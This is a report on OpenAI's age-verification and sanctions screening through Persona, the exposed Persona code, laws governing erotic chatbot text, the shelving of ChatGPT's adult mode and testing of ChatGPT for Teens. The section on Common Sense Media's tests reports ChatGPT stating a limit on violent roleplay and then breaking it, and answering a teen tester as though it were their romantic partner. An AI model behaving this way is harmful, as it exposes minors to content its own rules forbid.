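Harris, Persona's director of security, wrote that the domain had never had a federal customer or held customer data. He also pointed out that anyone who opens Persona's dashboard already downloads the same code in compressed form. That makes the exposure much less serious than a theft of passports. But Persona obscures its code to slow down people trying to defeat its fraud checks, and the source maps made it readable. Harris admitted that the company had no clear policy on source maps for test servers. It now bans public access to source maps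 everywhere.

Discord and Persona both told Gioino that Discord's trial had ended before the researchers found the files. HotHardware's *Discord Concludes Persona Age Check Pilot As UK Privacy Concerns Erupt* originally had a headline saying that Discord had dropped Persona after complaints, but the site changed it when Discord said it had set the end date in advance. Discord wrote in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that it had decided not to continue with Persona after the test. Song has disputed Discord's statement that Persona did not meet Discord's on-device rule, saying that Persona does offer on-device estimation.

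### The server named after OpenAI

The OpenAI server, "openai-watchlistdb", is separate from the one that exposed the code. celeste (2026), one of the three researchers, wrote in *the watchers, pt. 2* that they could not see its code or settings. The evidence that it exists comes from public records. Websites use security certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and the issuers record these certificates in public logs. The logs list certificates for this server starting in November 2023, renewed every 60 to 90 days for 27 months. The server also had its own fixed address on Google's cloud.

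The researchers argued that a company isolates a server when a breach would be especially damaging, and they took the name "watchlistdb" to mean that OpenAI might be compiling a watchlist of its own users. celeste noted that the server had been running for 18 months before OpenAI publicly disclosed any identity checks.

Song emailed celeste within hours of the original post but at first wrote nothing about this server. When celeste pressed him, he replied that it compares a user's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, and stores none of the data it receives. In a later email he wrote that the server's code contained "no code references whatsoever to any biometric processing". He also denied that any data Persona processes for OpenAI goes through Persona to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence bureau, or to FINTRAC, its Canadian counterpart. He said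 financial institutions can file reports to those agencies through Persona's software but must use their own credentials.

An undated customer story by Persona supports much of this account. In it, Jake Brill, a product lead at OpenAI, says the company uses Persona to screen new sign-ups against "international sanctions watchlists". OpenAI chose this method because asking everyone for a government document seemed excessive. The customer story is the closest thing to a public statement by OpenAI, which did not immediately respond to questions for DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies*.

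The separate server also had an ordinary explanation. Brill worried that any delay at sign-up would put people off, so OpenAI asked for each screening to take no more than 100 milliseconds. Persona set up dedicated machines in the same region as OpenAI's and cut the time to 18 milliseconds. Song told celeste that the separate server made it easier to handle a customer of OpenAI's size and to connect the two companies' systems.

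It is unclear how many lists OpenAI uses. Song named only the US Treasury's sanctions lists, while the customer story mentions more than 100 lists from around the world. Song's denials cover only Persona. The server returns possible matches even if it stores nothing, and he did not say how long OpenAI keeps them. He also could not rule out that OpenAI itself reports some users to the authorities.

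### Why a list of checks doesn't show which ones run

Persona sends the same dashboard code to all its customers, so the code has to include every feature any of them might use. Each customer's settings determine which features run. A bank might turn on the tool for reporting suspicious transactions, while a chat platform might use only age estimation, but both would download code that lists all 269 checks. Persona says no customer uses all of them.

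As evidence, the "Naughty chats" strings have a similar weakness, but the Persona code is further removed from ChatGPT because the researchers did not find it on an OpenAI system or on the server that screens OpenAI's users.

Some reports wrote as if every user went through every check on the list. L33tz wrote that the software performs 269 checks once a user verifies their identity. Biometric Update quoted Malwarebytes as writing that the software "performs" them, but the current version of Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) uses "can perform", which is accurate. DL News reported that the code had been in place since November 2023, but that is the date of the OpenAI server's first certificate, which doesn't show how old the dashboard code is.

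The code is still good evidence of what Persona could do for a customer that asked. OpenAI could turn on more checks, and ChatGPT users might not notice. Song says that Persona's compliance staff must first approve many of the more sensitive checks, but users can't see those decisions.

### Sorting the claims

celeste separated what anyone can check from what depends on Song's word. Adding the rumours that spread online gives three groups:

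| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Persona exposed dashboard code listing 269 checks | Confirmed by archived files and by Persona |
| Persona has had a server named after OpenAI since November 2023 | Confirmed by public certificate logs |
| The test server held no personal data | Persona's word |
| The OpenAI server uses only name, birth date and country, and stores nothing | Persona's word |
| No OpenAI data goes through Persona to FinCEN or FINTRAC | Persona's word |
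| Persona sends ChatGPT users' selfies to the US government | None |
| OpenAI keeps a watchlist of all its users | None beyond the server's name |
| The test server was linked to US immigration enforcement | None beyond a shared name |

The last rumour arose because Persona had named the test server "onyx", and the US immigration agency ICE bought a surveillance tool called Fivecast ONYX for $4.2 million. Persona says its engineer named the server after a Pokémon made of boulders because the system under test ran on several machines. Nobody outside the company can confirm that, but the researchers found no reference to ICE or Fivecast in the code.

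Persona's statement that it has no federal contracts is easier to check because such contracts are public. L33tz reported that Persona did not appear to hold any. The company is seeking some, which it says would cover only the security of government employees' accounts.

There is some reason to believe Song on the points that outsiders can't check. He answered in writing and gave celeste a signed declaration, knowing that celeste would publish everything. A false statement would be easy to prove if the OpenAI server's code became public. Song released the emails before celeste did, and celeste confirmed that they were authentic, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). But a chief executive facing a scandal has strong reasons to describe his product favourably, and an independent audit would be much better evidence.

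The declaration started another rumour. celeste posted it without the emails that explained it, and readers connected Persona with two Canadian projects mentioned in the declaration, one against money laundering in the cannabis trade and the other against images of child sexual abuse. celeste later wrote that neither had anything to do with Persona and called the posting a mistake. By then people were threatening junior Persona employees whose names the researchers had found in the code and published, and celeste took the names down.

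By celeste's count, Song fully answered 6 of the researchers' 18 questions and partly answered 3. Some of the 9 he left unanswered matter more to someone taking an age check than the sanctions server does. They include what unnamed experimental models do with selfies, and how often Persona's liveness software wrongly labels a real person "High Risk" and recommends rejecting them. Song promised to reply when his team had time. It is not known whether ChatGPT's age check uses either feature.

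### Why sanctions screening is not an age check

Persona does both sanctions screening and age verification for OpenAI, and the two are easy to confuse because both can involve a birth date. In sanctions screening, the birth date helps distinguish people who have the same name. Song wrote that businesses often screen "unverified profiles", meaning details that nobody has checked. A 15-year-old who claimed to have been born in 1990 would pass unless those details matched someone on a sanctions list. Years of sanctions screening would therefore not have kept minors out of "Naughty chats".

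Most adults never take an age check, but OpenAI screens new users for sanctions when they sign up. Persona puts the number of new users screened at millions a month. With an age-prediction gate, most adults would not have had to take a selfie, but Persona would still have received their names.

Song told celeste that more than 99 percent of matches across Persona's sanctions and political screening are false, and that 20 list entries cause over 40 percent of the false matches. This happens because very few people are under sanctions, while many innocent people share their names. If a million people signed up and 0.5 percent of them matched an entry, more than 4,950 of those 5,000 matches would be false at Song's rate. OpenAI's rate may differ because it doesn't use the political screening and has adjusted its matching rules.

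Those adjustments cut the number of matches by more than 40 percent during OpenAI's evaluation of Persona. The customer story lists the choices, such as whether to accept a partial name or only an exact one, and whether to compare the full birth date or just the year. Stricter matching rules flag fewer innocent people but make it easier for a sanctioned person to get through by changing a spelling or a date.

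People whose details match may face extra verification or a manual review. A ChatGPT user could therefore have to prove their identity to Persona because their name happens to match, even if OpenAI is sure they are an adult.

### One year or three

The researchers also noticed an apparent contradiction about how long Persona keeps data. In a passage quoted by DL News, they wrote that OpenAI told users "up to a year", but the code gave a maximum of three years and described government documents as retained "permanently".

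Song answered that three years is the longest Persona lets any customer keep data. Customers can choose a shorter period, and OpenAI has chosen one year, so both figures can be correct. Neither applies to age checks if, as Song also told celeste, Persona deletes the data from those checks immediately. Song did not explain the word "permanently", though a three-year maximum would rule out permanent storage.

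He also did not specify which of OpenAI's checks the one-year limit covers. It can't cover the sanctions screening if that server stores nothing, so it presumably covers identity checks, such as those OpenAI requires for some of its advanced models. If so, Persona could keep a picture of the same passport for a few days or for a year, depending on why OpenAI asked for it.

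## What the law requires before a chatbot can offer sexual text

Few of the laws in force in December 2026 would clearly have required OpenAI to check every adult's face or identity document before turning on "Naughty chats". Laws on online pornography mostly cover pictures and video, and laws on chatbots mostly cover those that act as a friend or partner, so neither kind usually covers erotic text from a general chatbot. A prediction gate, which admits anyone the software classifies as an adult, would therefore have been lawful in more places than readers might expect given its error rate. Australia is the most likely exception, and Britain plans rules that would make it another.

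### Britain's exception for text

Britain's age-check rule for online pornography would not have applied to "Naughty chats", because it exempts anything that "consists only of text", with or without emoji. Since January 2025, the *Online Safety Act 2023* has required services that publish other pornography to use age verification or age estimation, so that children are "not normally able to encounter" it. This includes material that software generates in response to a prompt, even if only the person who typed the prompt sees it.

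OpenAI could therefore have let ChatGPT write an erotic story without an age check under this rule, but a single pornographic illustration would have made the rule apply. A spoken version might have too, since Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists audio alongside images and video. OpenAI planned to leave out images, audio and video, which would have kept adult mode within the exemption.

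The Act also covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, and ChatGPT does both. This makes little difference to erotica, because sharing services' duty to keep pornography from children has a similar exception for text, and Ofcom notes that search services don't have to use highly effective age checks.

Ofcom enforces the pornography rule against chatbot companies. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reported an Ofcom investigation into the age checks of Novi, a company whose character chatbot had 100,000 to 300,000 monthly users in Britain.

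### What counts as "highly effective"

The Act requires an age check for pornography to be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) sets four criteria for this. The check must be accurate in laboratory tests. It must also be robust, meaning it works in real use and resists tricks that children can easily try. Finally, it must be reliable, giving reproducible results from trustworthy evidence, and fair to different groups of people.

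Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet this standard:

| Method | Evidence of age |
|---|---|
| Open banking | The user's bank confirms that they are over 18 |
| Photo ID matching | Software compares a document with a picture of the user taken during the check |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from the user's face |
| Mobile network check | The user's phone no longer has the network's filter for children |
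| Credit card check | The bank approves a card that only adults can hold |
| Email-based estimation | The user's email address is linked to services such as mortgage lenders |
| Digital identity service | An app shares a proof of age from an earlier check |

Ofcom rejects typed birth dates and tick-boxes, payment cards that minors can hold, and terms or warnings that merely tell children to stay away.

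Neither list includes predicting age from behaviour on the service itself. Ofcom does accept inferring age from an email address, presumably because the address can be linked to a business, such as a mortgage lender, that has already checked its customers' ages. Behaviour in chats involves no such check. To rely on behaviour alone, OpenAI would need evidence of effectiveness that it has not published. It would also need a way to deal with teenagers who open new accounts with false birth dates, since the robustness criterion covers easy tricks of this kind.

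Persona's checks use two methods from Ofcom's list, but Ofcom warns that using a listed method doesn't guarantee compliance. A service that estimates age should use a "challenge age", Ofcom's term for a safety margin above 18. OpenAI hasn't published its cut-off, which may not include such a margin. The document-only option for users who can't take a selfie would not count as photo ID matching.

The Act also requires a service under the pornography rule to publish a summary of the kinds of age check it uses and how it uses them. OpenAI's summary would have shown whether it had chosen a prediction gate or a universal check, though the Act doesn't require the summary to include error rates.

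### Britain's plan to close the gap

British ministers intend to restrict sexual chatbot features for children, and their announcements make no exception for text. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper from the technology department, DSIT, confirms a promise first made in June to make general chatbots withhold from children any feature that allows sexually explicit material or sexual role-play. "Naughty chats" closely fits that description. A separate ban will keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, but ChatGPT is not one of these.

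The government already has powers to make such rules without a new Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* names two Acts from April 2026 that the firm expects ministers to use. One, the Crime and Policing Act, gives ministers a power over illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Ordinary erotica is legal, so the other, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, is the more likely basis.

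The chatbot rules are not yet in force. DSIT promised regulations within a year of its July paper, and these will define which chatbots are covered. Regulations on social media come first, and those changes are due in spring 2027, according to the *Fact sheet* (2026) from Britain's culture department, DCMS.

DSIT has not specified how chatbots must check age, but it calls highly effective age assurance the "heart" of its approach. If Ofcom's existing test applies, age prediction alone would probably fail it. OpenAI might still not need a selfie or passport from every user. For the social media ban, DCMS expects many adults to avoid a new check because their account is linked to a credit card or an already age-verified email address. OpenAI could treat many paying subscribers the same way and send only the rest to Persona.

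### Australia's choice between blocking and checking

Of the rules in force, Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes are the most likely to have required more than age prediction. Industry groups wrote the codes, and eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, registered and enforces them. The codes relevant to chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*.

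In a statement on companion chatbots, eSafety said that a service must either prevent the chatbot from generating sexually explicit material or introduce "appropriate age assurance". ChatGPT complies by restricting erotica for everyone. Under adult mode, it would have relied on age assurance instead. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The codes probably cover erotic stories, but this is less certain. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) defines online pornography as "sexually explicit images or video", which doesn't mention text. But eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* justifies the codes by pointing to chatbots that have "sexually explicit conversations" with minors, and a rule against such conversations would achieve little if it ignored text.

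ChatGPT is not mainly a companion chatbot, but this is unlikely to exempt it, because the codes also apply to generative AI services. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) lists AI chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material as a first enforcement priority for 2026, and does not limit this to companion chatbots.

The service provider chooses the method, which must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. These criteria are similar to Ofcom's. CADE's *Australia expands age verification rules to AI chatbots* gives facial age estimation, digital identity wallets and photo ID as examples. It doesn't mention predicting age from behaviour, but its examples are not a complete list, and the government-funded trial in 2025 suggested that this method could work in some settings.

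A face or document check for every user of the setting would have been much easier to defend than age prediction alone. OpenAI could have argued that prediction was enough, because eSafety says it targets systemic failures rather than individual children who get through, so one resourceful 16-year-old would not put a company in breach. But a model that mistook 12 percent of minors for adults would fail repeatedly in the same way, and that could fairly be called a systemic failure.

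### Italy's deadline and Europe's guidelines

Italy is the only country singled out on OpenAI's help page on age prediction, which says Persona may ask users there for both a selfie and a government document. According to Kicevski's *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users’ ages from their activity*, an earlier version of the page gave Italian users 60 days after a prompt to finish the check, or OpenAI would disable certain unspecified features. The current page no longer mentions 60 days. OpenAI instead tells anyone who gets a required notice to follow the deadline shown in their account.

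OpenAI doesn't name the Italian rule behind this. The most likely origin is a 2023 dispute in which Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages. To lift the block, the Garante required OpenAI to ask for users' ages and plan a proper verification system, so as to keep out children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent. A 2025 Italian law on AI also requires parental consent for children under 14.

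These rules concern access to ChatGPT in general, and neither sets a standard for erotica. Italy's separate age-check law for pornography applies to sites and video platforms that distribute pornographic images and video, so it doesn't cover text. The general rules could still have had a large effect on "Naughty chats". An Italian who had already passed the combined check would have met even the strictest version of a universal check, and someone who had received a required notice could not have relied on age prediction alone.

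The European Union's guidance is stricter about pornography but probably doesn't apply to a private chat. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. They recommend age verification, based on a document or another reliable record, for pornography and other high-risk content. They treat age estimation as suitable mainly for lower risks, so a selfie alone, which Ofcom might accept, would generally not be enough.

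The guidelines are not binding in themselves, and they cover platforms that spread users' content to the public. A story that ChatGPT shows only to the person who asked for it doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission's proposed law on age checks for AI services would matter more if the EU adopted it.

European privacy law, however, limits how intrusive age checks can be. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, stated in February 2025 that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted. If a less intrusive check worked well enough, OpenAI would have had to explain why every adult needed to show a passport. A high error rate in age prediction would have made the passport requirement easier to justify.

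### California and the question of what a company knows

California's SB 243 doesn't require an age check, although the NYU Stern Center cited it as a law that chatbot age checks would have to satisfy. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that ChatGPT may qualify. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, but a chatbot can write an erotic story without doing either.

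Because SB 243's duties depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor, the law creates an odd incentive not to find out. When age prediction correctly identifies a 15-year-old, the company arguably knows the user's age and has duties towards them. If the software mistakes the same user for an adult, or if the company never estimates ages, the company can say it didn't know. A prediction gate would therefore satisfy SB 243, and a weaker check might too.

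Another California law, AB 1043, will make ignorance harder to claim. As signed in October 2025, it applies from 1 January 2027 and works as follows:

1. The person setting up a phone or computer gives the user's age or birth date.
2. The operating system places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult.
3. An app requests this age group when the user downloads and opens it.
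4. The app's developer then counts as knowing the user's age group, unless it has clear and convincing evidence of a different age.

Nobody has to show a face or a document. The signal depends on the age entered when the device was set up, so a teenager who bought their own phone could still claim to be 30. But if a parent entered the correct birth date, OpenAI would learn that the user was 16 even if the user had lied to ChatGPT and the prediction model had classified them as an adult. This would correct some of the cases in which a minor is wrongly accepted as an adult and nobody has a reason to appeal. OpenAI could still lawfully predict users' ages, but it could not ignore the device's signal just because its model predicted that the user was an adult.

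### The GUARD Act

The US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) was the strictest American proposal for chatbots until a committee substantially narrowed its scope. As introduced by Senator Josh Hawley two weeks after Altman's erotica post, the bill would have frozen every existing chatbot account until its owner supplied verifiable proof of age. ChatGPT would have had to check the age of all its users, whether or not it offered an adult mode.

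The amended version of the US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) requires age verification only for "AI companions" and bans minors from using them. A companion is a chatbot that simulates a continuing relationship or emotional interaction and also shows persistent affection, responds to the user's emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a lasting character. Medill (2026), a student news service, reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT. That distinction would be harder to maintain for a chatbot that regularly flirts with the same person and remembers the last conversation.

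If ChatGPT did count as a companion, the bill would let OpenAI check ages by means other than selfies and documents. The bill lists identity documents, bank records, and age information from a device or app store, but also allows any "commercially reasonable" method that can identify adults with reasonable certainty. OpenAI could argue that a good age-prediction model qualifies. However, it would have to repeat the check periodically, and it currently stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it.

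A separate part of the bill applies to every chatbot and plainly covers text. It would make it an offence, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, to offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it erotically describes sexually explicit conduct to minors. This part doesn't prescribe an age check, but a company with a weak one would risk prosecution. A prosecutor could cite warnings from OpenAI's own staff that the age estimate would let minors into adult mode. OpenAI could reply that every check makes mistakes and that accepting a small, measured risk is not reckless. That defence would be difficult with a 12 percent error rate, but a universal check would strengthen it considerably.

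The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate in May, but it is not law. In June the House passed a different package on children's online safety. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described the disagreement between the chambers. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some of which concern chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

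States may move faster. Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and criticized age verification as an ineffective idea borrowed from social media laws. Much will depend on definitions, as with the GUARD Act. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some key products.

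### The Supreme Court's ruling on Texas

American courts had often struck down laws requiring age checks for legal sexual material because they burden adults' freedom of speech. The Supreme Court made such laws much easier to defend in June 2025, when it voted 6 to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify that visitors are adults. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep minors away from material that is obscene for them includes the power to demand proof of age. It considered the burden on adults incidental and applied a more lenient test than the dissenting justices wanted.

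The Texas law would probably not have covered ChatGPT. It applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. ChatGPT mostly answers questions about things like homework and work emails, so its share is far smaller. Sites covered by the law must verify age with an identity document or transaction records, such as those for a mortgage or a job. OpenAI's method of predicting age from behaviour would be unlikely to qualify.

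The ruling matters more for future laws. A legislature could now require a document check for erotic text that is obscene for minors and expect to win in court. It is less clear that the same reasoning would protect the GUARD Act's checks on companion chatbots, because those would apply even to a chatbot that never mentions sex.

The table gives the position for erotic text from a general chatbot in December 2026.

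| Rule | Status | Would prediction alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| UK pornography duty | In force | Yes, because text is exempt; probably not for images, video or audio |
| UK plan for chatbots | Regulations due by July 2027 | Probably not |
| Australian codes | In force | Doubtful; a face or document check is safer |
| Italian requirements | OpenAI applies a special check | Not for users who get a required notice |
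| EU guidelines on minors | Published, not binding | Probably yes for private chats; no for pornography on platforms |
| California SB 243 | In force | Yes; it requires no age check |
| California AB 1043 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Yes, but OpenAI must also use the device's signal |
| GUARD Act | Not law | Possibly, with a risk of fines if minors get through |
| Texas age-check law | In force; upheld in 2025 | Yes, because ChatGPT is probably outside it |

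## How the adult mode was shelved while the age checks stayed

When OpenAI shelved adult mode in March 2026, it cited other priorities and a lack of research, not the law or its age checks. Newspapers reported a longer list of problems, including the share of minors whom the age-check software mistook for adults. In August the company built ChatGPT for Teens on the same software, where its mistakes have different consequences.

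### Two delays and an indefinite hold

Altman had promised erotica for December 2025, but that month he reportedly delayed it by declaring a "code red" and sending staff a memo that put ChatGPT's intelligence and personality first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. The delay also gave the company more time to work on age verification. Simo's new target was the first quarter of 2026.

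In January OpenAI briefed its outside advisers on the plan. It had announced the group on 14 October 2025, hours before Altman's post about erotica. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the group's role as advising the company and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. All eight members objected to adult mode, according to accounts of the Wall Street Journal's report. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

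The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already told the advisers it would go ahead despite their concerns. The company didn't shelve the mode for another two months, so the advisers' objection was probably not the only reason.

In early March an OpenAI spokesperson told Alex Heath's newsletter, Sources, that the company was delaying the launch again to work on things that mattered to more users. The spokesperson also said that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. That suggests adult mode itself wasn't ready, though Android Authority concluded that the team didn't seem to have hit any obstacles.

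The Wall Street Journal revealed the advisers' objections later that month. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times then reported on Wednesday 25 March that the mode was on indefinite hold. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* dated the company's statement to that Thursday.

OpenAI said the plan was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026), though some headlines said the company had dropped or buried it. In September, A Crítica still described the plan as postponed rather than cancelled, with no launch date.

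### The reasons OpenAI gave and the reasons others reported

During March, OpenAI's explanation changed from one about timing to one that also questioned the product. At the start of the month, it said other work came first. By the end, it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision. It told the Financial Times there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. It also wanted to drop "side quests", including Sora, the video app whose closure it had announced that week.

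People who spoke to the newspapers said OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. Staff worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. One senior employee left over the plan.

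Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had recently drawn bad publicity after users made it generate child sexual abuse material. This alarmed OpenAI's investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

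One way to judge how much the age checks mattered is to ask which objections would have disappeared if the checks had worked perfectly.

| Objection | Raised by | Would perfect age checks remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other work matters to more users | OpenAI | No |
| Too little research on sexual chats and attachment | OpenAI | No |
| Users may become dependent | Advisers and staff | Only for minors |
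| The models also write illegal scenarios | People who spoke to the Financial Times | No |
| Too much risk for a small return | Investors | Partly |
| Minors would get in | Advisers and staff | Yes |

Most of the objections would have remained. OpenAI could also have reduced the age problem without dropping the feature by requiring a Persona check from every user who wanted it. That would have put off some adults, but a company otherwise keen to launch would probably have tried it. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* likewise reported that investor criticism and staff resistance were decisive.

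Errors in the age checks still mattered because they increased the risk that worried investors. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among the main risks to its business, according to The Next Web. Exposing a 14-year-old to erotica would have brought worse publicity than exposing an adult who later regretted it. Both newspapers reported an error rate above 10 percent, which OpenAI again defended as normal for the industry.

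OpenAI didn't mention the age checks when it explained why it shelved adult mode, but that is weak evidence that they didn't matter. The company is defending itself in court over harm to teenagers, so it has good reason not to announce that it can't reliably identify them. The reported reasons are also uncertain because they come largely from unnamed people. The age errors probably weakened an already weak case for launching, and a better age model alone would not have saved adult mode.

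### From guarding one feature to choosing a version

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Notebookcheck reported that the company was releasing it worldwide on free and paid plans and expected to finish within two weeks. It works within ChatGPT, rather than as a separate app. OpenAI turns on settings, instructions and filters for users who say they are minors or whom it predicts to be minors. Adults placed in the teen version can still leave it by verifying their age through Persona.

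The restrictions go well beyond sex. The teen version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI's rules also forbid first-person sexual or violent roleplay with teenagers, even when it isn't graphic. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the chatbot must not use romantic language or terms of endearment with them. The teen version also has homework tools and reminders to take a break. Parents who link their own account can block use at certain hours and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

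Adult mode would have used the age model to keep minors out of one feature. ChatGPT for Teens uses it to choose which version of the whole chatbot someone gets, so the same error rate has different consequences. If 1,000 minors told ChatGPT they were adults and the model mistook 12 percent of them for adults, the rate reported in March, 120 would get the adult version.

Without age prediction, all 1,000 minors would use the adult version of ChatGPT. The model moves 880 of them to the teen version and leaves the other 120 where they were, so those 120 are no worse off. Without adult mode, ChatGPT offers erotica to none of the 1,000. Launching adult mode with a prediction gate would have made it available to the 120 minors the model misses. Not all of them would have turned it on, but those who did would have been worse off because of the launch.

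This comparison holds only while the adult version stays as it is. In January OpenAI presented sorting users by age as a way both to protect teenagers and to treat adults like adults. If OpenAI trusts the model enough to relax the adult version's restrictions, the 120 minors will be worse off than if the model had never existed. The teen version can also do harm if parents supervise less because they wrongly believe it is on.

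On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age or aren't logged in. Another gap is that someone who isn't logged in has no account history for the model to use. OpenAI could avoid this problem in a setting such as "Naughty chats" by requiring an account, but doing the same for ordinary conversation, which is the default, would mean making everyone log in.

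### What Common Sense Media tested

In October, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published the results of tests using more than 4,000 prompts. About half were sent from 13 July to 17 August, before the August launch, and the rest from 25 August to 28 September, after it. Most of the accounts were for invented users who gave ages from 13 to 17. OpenAI places such users in the teen version based only on the age they give, so most of the testing concerned content limits and parental controls rather than age detection.

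The largest set of questions had 390 prompts about mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed the prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and counted what the replies to those 201 contained.

| The reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
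| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that included a hotline fell most for depression, from 63 percent to 3 percent. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88 percent to 77 percent. The clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound, and better in some areas than before the launch.

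OpenAI replied that in its own data, which covered many more conversations, hotline information appeared more often for users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true, since real teenagers ask different things than testers do, and the number of hotlines shown could rise because more users had crises or because OpenAI had identified more of them as minors. The Youth AI Safety Institute also acknowledged that the underlying model might have changed between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the decline.

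Both rounds used accounts with teenage birth dates, which already had some protections before August, so these figures compare older teen protections with newer ones. They don't measure what a minor loses when the software mistakes them for an adult. To measure that, testers would have to send the same prompts from teen and adult accounts and compare the replies.

On sexual content, the part most relevant to "Naughty chats", ChatGPT kept refusing direct requests for roleplay but was easier to draw into a relationship indirectly. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as though it were the user's partner. On violence, it sometimes stated a limit and then broke it, for instance by refusing to act out a scene with a gun and then starting the scene in the next sentence.

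### The dispute over parental alerts and homework

The parental alerts did badly. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert to a parent. Longer tests, which ran for weeks, triggered four alerts.

OpenAI said that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing had finished too early. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but didn't publish how many accounts were in each group, which makes the dispute hard to settle. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment, so parents who had relied on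 alerts during the first evening would have had no warning of the delay.

Some of the disagreement is about what parental controls are for. A parent can set hours when new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. A teenager can leave the mode by deleting a short prefix from a message, and when testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made leaving possible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That may be good teaching, but a parent who sets a schedule probably expects Study mode to stay on during those hours.

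The Associated Press report *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. If anything, this funding gave Common Sense Media a reason to be lenient, but its verdict was harsh.

### Up to two weeks to predict an age

The assessment included a smaller test of age detection, in which accounts registered to 19-year-olds were used for seven days as young adolescents would use them, and they stayed in the adult version. OpenAI's reply to Fried supports the simpler of the two explanations considered earlier, that the test was too short. The company said that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that it deliberately relies on several signals, not on a user's stated age alone. Until it makes a prediction, users get extra content protections, though weaker than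 those in ChatGPT for Teens.

The test therefore can't show that the model would ultimately have missed these users, though a three-week test could. The testers saw no new safeguards when they said they were 13, but that doesn't contradict OpenAI, because the temporary protections may apply from an account's first day.

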